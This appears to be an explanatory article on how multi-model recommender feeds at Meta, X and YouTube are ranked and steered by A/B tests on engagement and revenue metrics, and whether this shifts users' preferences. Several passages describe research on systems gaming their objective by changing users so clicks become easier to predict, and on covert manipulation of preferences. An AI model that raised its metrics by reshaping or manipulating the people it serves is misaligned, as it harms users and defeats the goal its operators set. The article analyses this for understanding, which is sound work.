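# How A/B testing on business metrics shapes recommender systems and their users

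## What a recommender system is and how A/B tests steer it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social feed, videos to watch next or products in a shop. Search engines do similar work when they rank pages for a query. The largest of these systems consist of many models working in sequence. The companies that run them decide which changes to keep by A/B testing, in which they give a random group of users the changed version and compare that group with users who keep the current one. A feed that has existed for years is the product of thousands of these tests. Most of the measurements record what people do, such as how long they watch, whether they come back and what they buy. Researchers have therefore asked whether the process could favour feeds that change what people want, even if nobody intends it.

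### From a billion videos to one list

A video app may have a billion items in its catalogue and only a few hundred milliseconds to show a user a list. That is too little time to examine every item carefully, so the system narrows the catalogue in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper from the e-commerce recommendation team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gives typical sizes: the first stage picks thousands of candidates, a lightweight scoring model cuts them to hundreds, and a heavier model sets the final order using more information about each item and how well it fits the user.

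Each model has a narrow task. Meta's public description *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists some of these tasks. One is to predict how likely the user is to scroll past a post. Another is to predict whether the user will click a link that leads out of Facebook, and how long they will stay there. A third is to predict whether the user will open the list of people who reacted to a post. A value formula, usually a weighted sum, then combines such predictions into one score per item, and the system orders the items by score.

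The user watches two clips to the end, skips five, sends one to a friend and closes the app. The app logs all of this. Engineers train the next version of each model on logs like these, so tomorrow's list depends on how the user responded to today's. Today's list depended in the same way on what earlier models had shown.

A component is a model or rule with a narrow task. The composite is the whole deployed system, including the components and the rules that join them. Instagram's composite contains over 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), and they rank comments, notifications and suggested tags as well as posts. Some newer systems have fewer separate parts. ByteDance's engineers merged their three stages into a single neural network and trained it on all three tasks together. The distinction between component and composite still applies, because the network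 has narrow tasks to learn, while the headline result in *OneTrans-V2*, a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold, is a result for the composite.

### From an idea to a launch

Suppose an engineer at the same company suspects that the ranking model gives too much weight to clips that people start and too little to clips they finish. The engineer changes what counts as a good outcome in the training data and trains a new version of the model, which takes hours. The engineer first checks the new model using only old logs, to see whether it gives higher scores to the clips that people watched for a long time. If it does, the change goes to live users.

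Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes that stage for its search engine. A test usually starts with 0.1% of people, whom Google compares with a control group that doesn't get the change. Analysts look at many measures, including what people click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click a result. Experienced engineers and data scientists then review the data and decide whether to launch the change to everybody. Google reports 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches for 2023. A launched change becomes part of the version that the next change must improve on.

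Most single steps are tiny. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle at YouTube, where software agents now do much of the engineer's part, and reports several launches that each moved a YouTube-wide measure by 0.05% or 0.06%. According to Meta, doubling a model's computing cost might be worthwhile for a 1% gain in time spent on Instagram, but probably not for 0.05%. Instagram launches more than ten models a week. If a hundred launches in a year each added 0.05% and the gains compounded, time spent would rise by about 5%, though no single launch would have looked like a decision to raise it that much.

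Two kinds of optimisation are at work here, one inside the other. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the terms inner loop and outer loop, which come from research on algorithms that tune other learning algorithms. The inner loop trains a learner on its own task. The outer loop takes the results of that training as its data and selects among learners. In their experiments the outer loop was itself an algorithm. In a company it is the whole routine of testing, review and launch, and it selects among versions of the composite. Wang and colleagues write the two levels as formulas:

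$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,\Phi)$$

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

The first line describes the inner loop. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to minimise the error, L, on the logged behaviour, D. The error measures how well the model does at a stand-in task, which engineers chose because a computer can optimise it directly. Φ covers everything the engineers decide beforehand: the model's structure, the training method and the definition of a good outcome. The engineer who wanted finished clips to count for more changed Φ.

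The second line is the outer loop, which searches for the Φ whose trained model does best on M, the north-star metrics the company uses to judge the product, while keeping costs G, such as training expense, within a limit C. The company can't compute M from the logs in advance. It has to measure M on live users, which takes days or weeks and gives noisy results. In practice, the company compares a handful of candidates and keeps the best of them, without ever finding the best possible Φ.

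### A bounded task and an unbounded outcome

Training rewards the scroll-past model only for predicting scrolls correctly, not for whether the user will still open the app next month. Yet the company may keep a version of the composite that contains this model because it brings more people back next month. The company then keeps or changes the composite based on an outcome that none of its components is trained to optimize.

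Some components, however, do look beyond the next click. YouTube's ranking model estimates the longer-term value of an ordering, using a reward that engineers construct from a user's behaviour over a session. This reward is still a stand-in for the north-star metrics, and Wang and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees the two will match, which is why they need the outer loop.

An outer loop might find ways to improve a system's score that the engineers did not intend. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Because the score counts only correct predictions, the system can raise it either by predicting better or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. In many settings, including news, the researchers consider the second method a kind of cheating, in which the engineers specified the goal but left the means open.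 They add that changes in users are not bad in themselves, and that some are desirable.

AI safety researchers had another reason to look at this case. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that very capable AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks instead of one agent pursuing its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler thought an arrangement of services avoided several classic dangers, but warned that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour and that competition often favours systems that manipulate human choices. Recommender systems are a large, long-deployed example of narrow parts under that sort of pressure to produce outcomes.

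### Three claims

Arguments about feeds often slide between three statements.

- **(a)** A feed that a company selected by its metrics shows different content from an alternative feed, such as one in order of posting time.
- **(b)** That content changes the people who see it.
- **(c)** Versions of the feed won their tests partly because they changed people.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. To establish (a), a researcher only has to compare what two feeds display. To establish (b), a researcher has to assign people to feeds at random and then measure the people, preferably with questions or choices outside the app. Even a clear positive result for (b) provides little evidence for (c), which is about why the company kept this version of the feed and dropped the alternatives.

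A change in who makes up an audience can also be mistaken for a change in its members. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet that publishes inflammatory material, attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate ones away. The average reader is now more extreme, though any individual reader's views may not have changed. Claim (b) is about changes in the same person over time.

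### What counts as a preference shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) say that a feed can affect behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences, and they concentrate on preferences. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and an item as another list, $x_t$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^T x_t$, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. With only two features, cooking and football, a user might have preferences (0.2, 0.9). A pure cooking clip, (1, 0), is then worth 0.2. If a month of cooking clips raises the value of the same clip to 0.6, the user has undergone a preference shift.

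People's tastes change even without a recommender, so measuring how much a recommender shifts them requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the path that preferences would take if the user saw random recommendations, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. This choice is debatable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which also measures change against a baseline, notes that the appropriate baseline varies with a person's culture and stage of development.

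It is easy to confuse a shift in a user's preferences with the system discovering a taste the user already had. Suppose cooking had been worth 0.6 to the user all along and the system had wrongly guessed 0.2. When the system corrects its guess, the feed fills with cooking, the user watches it, and the log looks much as it would after a real shift. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, describes how such an error can last. A system that underrates a taste rarely shows the relevant content, so the user has few chances to reveal the taste. Temporarily showing more of that content gives the user those chances, and the feed stays different afterwards because the system has learned from the responses.

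The user may be learning too. People often need experience to find out what they value, as *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues, and what they are shown can help them find out or sustain a mistaken belief. Someone who tries cooking videos for the first time and loves them has arguably both discovered a taste and acquired one, and we can't tell from click logs which description is right.

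A person can form a habit, where a cue triggers a behaviour automatically, without their preferences changing. They may start opening the app without thinking whenever a lift is slow to arrive, yet still choose the same clip from any pair as they would have a year ago. Such habits can matter a great deal to a company that counts return visits.

Manipulation is a narrower and more loaded idea than preference shift. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sets out four aspects to examine: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it does so with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it is harmful. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) relies on a definition under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require a human-like mind. Other accounts focus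 mainly on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

A preference shift can have none of these marks. Someone who wants to care more about classical music may welcome a feed that makes that happen. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that we can tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by knowing a person's preferences about their own preferences. Standard engagement metrics don't include this information. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that completely replaced a user's tastes would still score well if the user stayed engaged.

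### By-products and selected-for effects

Claim (c) depends on a distinction from the philosophy of biology between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, explains it with a sorting toy that holds round marbles, all red, and square marbles in other colours. The marbles pass through a filter with round holes, and only red ones reach the bottom. The toy has selected red marbles, but it has selected them for being round, since a round green marble would also have dropped through. In biology, selection *for* a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection *of* a trait means only that organisms with the trait do better on average, for whatever reason.

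In a feed, redness corresponds to a by-product. Suppose a new version loads faster, and it wins its test because people wait less and so watch more. It also shows more cooking clips, and some users develop a taste for cooking, but they would have watched just as much without that taste. The feed changed these users, so (b) is true, but their new taste did not help the version win.

A selected-for effect is like roundness. For example, another version might put the first parts of serial stories near the top. During the first week of a three-week test, users who had never cared for serials might come to like them and return for the next parts, and those extra visits would put the version ahead. If their tastes had not changed, it would have tied with the old version. The preference shift would therefore be part of the reason the company launched the change.

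A launch rule can select for a shift in users' tastes even if nobody involved wanted it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that talk of selection for a trait requires either a conscious chooser or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that biology has neither. Sober replied that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, and that Fodor had conceded as much about the toy, whose holes determine what gets through. Likewise, if changed tastes raised the metric and the metric decided the launch, the change in tastes was selected for.

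A taste that forms after a test has ended cannot have helped a version win that test, however strong the taste becomes. The usual test result is a single total, such as 0.05% more watch time. It does not show how much of the gain came from matching existing tastes better and how much came from new tastes. To separate the two, a researcher would have to know what users wanted before and during the test, and whether the gain came from the users whose wants had changed.

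## How many models combine into one ranked feed

Meta and X (formerly Twitter) have published enough to trace most of a post's path from the catalogue to the screen. Meta describes the Facebook and Instagram feeds in prose. X has released much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. It released the first version in 2023 and a rewritten one in January 2026, which it has updated several times since. In both companies' systems, some stages use models trained on logs of user behaviour, and others follow rules and numbers that people set.

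### Finding candidates

According to Meta, Facebook's first stage gathers the posts shared by a user's friends, Pages and groups, except those the company has flagged for breaking its rules. This stage involves no machine learning. X does much the same for followed accounts, using a program that keeps everyone's recent posts in memory and looks up the ones by those accounts.

To retrieve posts from strangers, X (2026) describes a two-tower model in the notes to its published code. The model consists of two neural networks. One turns the user's features and history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The system combines the two lists with the same calculation used for the cooking clip and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. A post's list doesn't depend on who is looking, so the system can work it out once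 and reuse it for every user. Engineers usually train the two networks in such a model on logs of past engagement, adjusting both until a user's list gives higher totals with posts the user engaged with than with other posts.

The output is a pool of candidates in no final order. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the version that X released in September 2025 backwards from the finished feed. That version gathered about 1,700 candidates per request and used about 35 sources to find posts from strangers. If no source retrieves a post, it can't appear among the ranked posts, however highly the later models would have scored it.

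### The light ranker and the main ranker

Facebook next runs a small, fast model that picks roughly 500 posts, using information such as who wrote each post, how the user has interacted with that person before, and how many friends liked it. Instagram's light model picks about 700, and about 500 of them receive a full score, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. Engineers commonly train a light ranker on the same logs as the main ranker, or on the main ranker's scores, so that it learns to predict, with less computation, which posts the main ranker would score highly. X's 2026 notes list no separate light ranker. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked or muted accounts, and the rest go to the main ranker.

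X's main ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The company adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by the AI company xAI. The ranker takes in the user's recent engagement history and the candidate posts, then estimates a set of probabilities for each post, and X lists fifteen in its notes. They include the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, open the author's profile or follow the author. Four others are the chances that the user will mark the post "not interested", report it, mute the author or block the author.

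Meta explains in its account of feed ranking that Facebook uses more than 100 prediction models. Most predict clicks, comments, shares or viewing time. One set of predictions is based on surveys that ask people whether a post was worth their time.

For a yes-or-no action, the usual training method is to compare the prediction with what happened and calculate a penalty:

$$\ell = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

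Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the user took the action and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when p is close to 1 and the user didn't take the action, or when p is close to 0 and the user did. Over many similar cases, the average penalty is lowest when p equals the share of cases in which people took the action. If 10 out of 100 comparable users liked a post, the best prediction for the next user is 0.10. Training therefore favors accurate predictions, whether or not the user likes the post.

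The individual components of a feed's ranking system mostly predict what the viewer will do next, but there are exceptions. One of Facebook's predictions estimates how likely a user's interaction with a Page's post is to encourage the Page's administrator to share more content that the user will value. Facebook therefore ranks posts partly by how the user's interaction is predicted to affect another person's future behaviour.

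### One score from many predictions

X's value formula is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Each $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the user takes an action, and each $w_i$ is the weight for that action. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post ranks lower if the user seems likely to object to it. Facebook also lowers posts that it expects a user to hide, report or give an angry reaction.

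Take two posts and only two actions. For post A, the ranker predicts a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of w, the scores are:

$$A = 0.10 + 0.01w \qquad\qquad B = 0.04 + 0.03w$$

With w at 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. With w at 3, both score 0.13. With w at 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, so B ranks first. Changing w reverses the order without retraining any model or changing any of the four predictions, so the predictions are as accurate as before.

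B overtakes A when the comment weight is more than three times the like weight, because A's advantage in likes (0.06) is three times B's advantage in comments (0.02). Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, since doubling both would double every score without changing the order.

Raising w lifts every post in the feed that resembles B, with fewer likes and more arguments, questions or jokes in the comments. The company can use its logs to measure how often people comment, but how many likes a comment should be worth is a judgement about what the company wants from the feed. People choose the weights, or software tunes them, and the company can then compare the choices in A/B tests.

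Meta says the weight of each prediction varies with the person and the content. A like is a strong sign of value from someone who likes posts often, but time spent reading may be more informative for people who never use the like button.

### Rules that change the order again

After scoring the posts, X's system lowers the score of further posts by an author who already has one near the top, so that one prolific account doesn't fill the screen. It then adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, sorts the list, and removes posts that have been deleted or that it classifies as spam, violence or gore.

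In the September 2025 code, the default adjustment multiplied a stranger's score by 0.75, and Bekavac and Mayer found a second factor of 0.75 for replies. A stranger's reply therefore kept only 0.5625 of its score. In the example, the first factor alone can undo the effect of the higher comment weight. If w is 5 and a stranger wrote post B, its score falls from 0.19 to 0.1425, and A, at 0.15, leads again even though the predictions haven't changed.

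Only some of these later steps are trained on data. A rule about repeated authors just needs a number that somebody picks. Integrity filters usually depend on classifiers, which engineers train on examples of forbidden or unwanted content. Twitter's 2023 release included the training code for one such classifier, with eight labels for kinds of abuse. X's newer code has filters that can use labels from Grok, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that the September 2025 release showed the filter without defining what counted as "spam" or "low quality".

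Facebook first ranks the posts from friends, Pages and groups, then mixes in suggested posts, and finally adds ads. The suggested posts come from a separate AI system with its own models, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. X's May 2026 update included a module that places ads and keeps them away from sensitive posts. The user's feed therefore merges several rankings, and changing the mix can alter how the feed feels even if each ranking stays the same.

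### What the large model replaced

Some of Twitter's preferences appeared in its 2023 code as simple multipliers. The code multiplied the score of an author who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for users who followed that author and by 2 for users who didn't. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release heavily redacted and incomplete, but readers could still find those multipliers. Messing also reported weights from an accompanying file, which made one reply worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the author of the post answered it.

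By September 2025 the explicit boosts were gone or remained only in code that no longer ran. The ranking model now received the author's checkmark status as one input among many. It could have learned to favour paying authors, disfavour them or ignore the checkmark, and the code did not show which.

The 2026 rewrite went further. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the transformer learns what is relevant to each user from engagement histories. A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that a person decided the model should see, such as how often the user has replied to this author in the past month. Removing these features takes away many small human decisions and the code needed to maintain them, but also places where an outsider could look for a preference. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued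 that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts will learn to favour content that provokes strong reactions, including insults and disinformation, even if nobody writes a rule telling it to. This was a first assessment of the January code, and testing it would require the trained model that X runs and the data behind it. X's May update includes a trained model that anyone can run, but it is a miniature with only two layers.

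People still decide which actions the transformer predicts, how much each prediction counts, which posts the filters remove, and how the system treats multiple posts by the same author, posts from strangers, and ads.

The choice of which actions to predict can matter as much as the weights given to them. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* examined the January 2026 code and found predictions for 19 kinds of engagement, but none for clicks on links that lead out of X. Leaving out an action in effect gives it a weight of zero, so a post that people value mainly for its link to a good article would get no credit for those clicks and would tend to rank below posts that keep people on X. PPC Land describes this as a hidden penalty. The code alone can't show how large the effect was, since readers who like an article may also like or share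 the post. By August the gap had closed, at least on paper, as JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists opening a link among the predictions.

Something similar may have happened with posts from friends. In July 2026, X changed its code to prioritize posts from mutuals, people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026) remarked in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that the change seemed like one that shouldn't have been needed.

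### The weights become public

Bekavac and Mayer's audit found that X's September 2025 code contained 30 weights, all with a default value of 0.0, which makes the weighted sum zero for every post. The real values came from settings outside the release, so a reader could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's score. Dataconomy reported that X also left the weights out of the January 2026 release, citing "security reasons".

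That changed in August 2026, when X released more of the code that affects a post's visibility. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on a reading of the weights by Business Insider:

| Predicted action | Approximate weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
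| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |

A reply was therefore worth ten likes, well above the three at which the posts in the example switch order. With these weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17.

The negative weights are much larger. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, put the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2. Suppose the ranker also gives post B a 0.002 chance of a "not interested", or two in a thousand viewings, and gives A none. B's score drops by 0.0864, from 0.17 to about 0.084, which puts A first again despite B's clear lead in replies.

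Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the "not interested" weight had changed four more times, reaching −55.72, and the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. If the August and December readings are both correct, one expected "not interested" cancelled about 86 expected likes in August and about 79 in December, so the penalty had become slightly milder relative to likes, even though its weight was more negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often change their weights, and that Twitter had already updated its 2023 file once by the time the article appeared.

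Other late-2026 changes show that a prediction may have no effect on the ranking. In October, Elon Musk said X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick found a related prediction in the December code, for whether a viewer will finish a video, but its weight was zero. However accurate that prediction is, it won't affect the order of posts until someone raises the weight.

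The December code also has labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, the ranking doesn't count predicted replies for a post with such a label. The rule discards even an accurate prediction of hundreds of replies, because the post fished for them. Mick couldn't confirm that the final switch for this rule was on.

### Why accurate components do not settle what the composite does

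Two feeds can use equally accurate prediction models and still favour different posts, so checking the models' accuracy can't show which posts a feed favours. In the example with posts A and B, one feed favours widely liked posts and the other favours argued-over ones because they use different values of w, which isn't a property of any model. Feeds can also differ in the factor for strangers, in which actions are on the list, or in whether a rule cancels one term of the sum.

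The inspector's finding also concerns posts one at a time. X designed its ranker so that candidate posts can't influence each other's scores. This makes the scores consistent and lets the system store and reuse them, but no prediction takes the rest of the list into account. For example, the ranker may correctly predict a 3% reply rate for each of five posts about the same quarrel. A user who sees all five together might reply less by the fifth, or stay up late scrolling. The rule about repeated authors doesn't catch this case if each post has a different author.

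Large weights also magnify small prediction errors. Mick gives the December weight for a report as −234. If the predicted chance of a report is too high by 1 in 2,000, the post loses 0.117 points, the same loss as if its predicted chance of a like fell by 16 or 17 percentage points. A model with a very low average error can still misrank many posts if its errors are in the predictions with large weights.

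The weights in the composite score are easier to interpret than a neural network, and people chose them, often for stated reasons. If a company finds its feed full of arguments, it can lower the weight on replies the same day. The resulting feed is hard to predict from the weights, because it also depends on what people post and how they respond. Articles like Hutchinson's aim to help people write posts that score well, and the labels for reply-fishing are meant to limit one way of doing that.

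The weights are also easy to test. In the September 2025 code, the settings could differ between experiment groups, so X could run an A/B test on the weights alone. The code also had a switch, off by default, that would vary the weights at random by user and day. A new version of the composite can therefore win an A/B test and become the new feed even if none of its models changed. If that version also changed what its users wanted, inspecting the models would not distinguish it from the old one.

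## What engagement and revenue metrics measure, and what they miss

A company can't tell from its models and weights what a feed does for its users, so it measures how they behave. It can measure clicks and viewing time within minutes, while return visits take days or months to count. Advertising revenue depends on all three. But people can click more, watch more and come back more often while getting less out of the feed.

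### From clicks to revenue

For a feed that earns its money from advertising, revenue is the product of five numbers:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{people} \times \text{visits per person} \times \text{posts per visit} \times \text{ads per post} \times \text{revenue per ad}$$

Retention affects the first two numbers, and engagement during a visit mostly affects the third. If the ads are the same, an hour brings in the same money whether the user enjoyed it or regretted it.

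Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams inside these companies often have targets for short-run engagement, but that the leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in it. Retention matters commercially because sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper on Pinterest's recommender.

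Companies still rank posts by predicted clicks, comments and viewing time because retention can't be traced to any single post. If a user sees 200 posts on Monday and opens the app again on Tuesday, nobody knows which of the 200 brought them back. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* makes the same point about the goal of keeping users entertained, which can't determine which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. A click can be traced to one post immediately, but Cunningham, quoted in GPP's *What does focusing on engagement mean for the platforms*, notes that engagement "necessarily measures the immediate reaction of a user to a piece of content".

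The statement that a platform "maximises engagement" can therefore mean several things. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a daylong workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. They distinguish four levels of objective:

| Level | What the company uses it for | Typical measures |
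|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judging a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout comparison | Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months | Change in active users, posts seen and quality |
| Launch test | Deciding on one change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, posts seen and quality |
| Value formula | Ordering the posts | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

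Companies mostly use the measures in the lower rows as substitutes for those in the top row, without knowing exactly how good the substitutes are. Ideally, a company would weight its value formula to maximise long-term retention. Finding the best weights by experiment takes many large, long tests, so a company can try only a few combinations. Logs contain far more data, but people who comment a lot may differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they return. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the industry has no agreed method for choosing the weights.

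Companies sometimes discover that a metric is a poor substitute for what they care about. Until 2012, YouTube maximised clicks, but a misleading thumbnail can attract a click from someone who closes the video five seconds later. YouTube then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

### What ranking by engagement achieves

Several platforms have kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. The public figures mostly measure time spent. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. In 2020 experiments, it fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's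 long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

These experiments compared a nearly chronological feed with the company's full ranking, which contains many terms besides predicted engagement. They show that the full ranking helps retain users, but not how much of that effect comes from the engagement predictions alone. They also measured effects only on viewers, though ranking can change what people post.

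Some of the other terms are meant to lower engagement. Many workshop participants had found that the posts with the highest predicted engagement tended to be of low quality, such as clickbait, and platforms give weight to quality scores to push such posts down. At Facebook and YouTube, the early effect of changing how quality affected ranking later reversed. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

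A company can detect a clickbait problem by tracking retention for long enough. But Cunningham observes that nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech tend to raise retention as well as engagement, and users often say they like such content. A company that wants less of it needs a reason other than retention, such as pressure from advertisers, regulators or the press, or its own ethics.

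Companies can also ask users whether they are satisfied with the product, but the answers rarely change enough to decide a launch. Even Facebook's large shift towards "meaningful social interactions" produced barely significant changes, or none, in satisfaction with the feed. An internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A company may therefore never get a clear result on satisfaction, while it can get one on viewing time within a week.

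### How a longer session can leave a user worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of a feed with the example of a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. The platform in the model likewise can see only what its users do, even though its sole aim is to make them happy.

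The model treats each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. If the current clip appeals to the impulsive one, the user moves on to the next clip automatically. Otherwise, the reflective one takes over and can close the app. It also decides whether to open the app, by predicting how the whole session will turn out. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective one's preferences as what the user actually wants.

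After each clip, the reflective side still has an interest in another with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) clips. Each of these is worth v on average and uses up time that the user could have spent on something worth W. Once that interest has run out, further clips are worth nothing to the reflective side, but each clip has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side and so keeping the user there for one more. This adds p/(1 − p) clips on average, each at a cost of W. The expected results for a user who opens the app are:

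$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{clips watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Suppose that v is 1.5 and W is 1, and that a company compares four versions of its feed:

| Version | q | p | Clips watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
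| Clips that hold the user's real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish clips | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more moreish clips | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen the average session from five clips to six. One makes the user better off and the other worse off, but a company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. The last version has the longest sessions and leaves the user with no benefit. In the model, whenever the company can vary only moreishness, the feed with the most engagement gives the user a net benefit of zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes a visit worse than staying away, so the user quits abruptly after a period of record use.

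Content that is harder to stop watching isn't always worse, because it may also be more enjoyable. Engagement can mislead even when no clip is hard to stop watching. For example, someone may spend time on a long series of instructional videos when they needed only one short video.

Retention partly helps with this problem. If people differ in what else they could be doing, those with the best alternatives leave first as the feed gets worse. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that a company should be suspicious of a change that lengthens sessions while fewer people visit. But the user in the table would still open the app if the net benefit fell from 2.5 to 1.5, so that user's visits would not reflect the loss. The model also assumes that people predict their sessions correctly. Someone who opens the app every evening expecting five clips, but always watches seven or eight, would keep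 returning even if the visits did them more harm than good, and both session length and retention would look healthy.

All of this can happen without any change in users' preferences. The model treats users as static, so what they want on reflection is the same after a year of scrolling as it was on the first day. Many people regret the time they spend on feeds, but this alone is weak evidence for claim (b), that feeds change people, because a feed can produce the same regret by serving an impulse they already had.

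### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 test of whether people want the posts that an engagement ranking picks for them. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these posts in random order and answered questions about the emotions the author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, any political content, and whether they wanted to see posts like this one on Twitter.

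The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit that reflects how much scores vary among the chronological posts. By that measure the ranked posts were more partisan (0.24 SD) and expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Anger stood out among the emotions, most of all in political posts:

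| Ranked posts compared with chronological posts, in SD | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers reported that the ranked posts made them happier, but also more angry, sad and anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since platforms test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to things that make them feel good.

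Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but the political posts it selected were ones people said they wanted less. Across all posts, people slightly preferred the ranked selection, so the study doesn't support the broader complaint that engagement ranking fills feeds with posts nobody wants. The answers are also somewhat uncertain, because people may tell a researcher that they want fewer political quarrels than they really do.

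The researchers next built a third feed for each person from the ten posts, out of the same twenty or so, that the person most wanted to see. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and political hostility. Partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts reduced hostility without this drawback. The exercise gives a limited idea of what such a ranking would do across a whole platform, because it used only about twenty posts per person, and Twitter had already selected about half of them for engagement.

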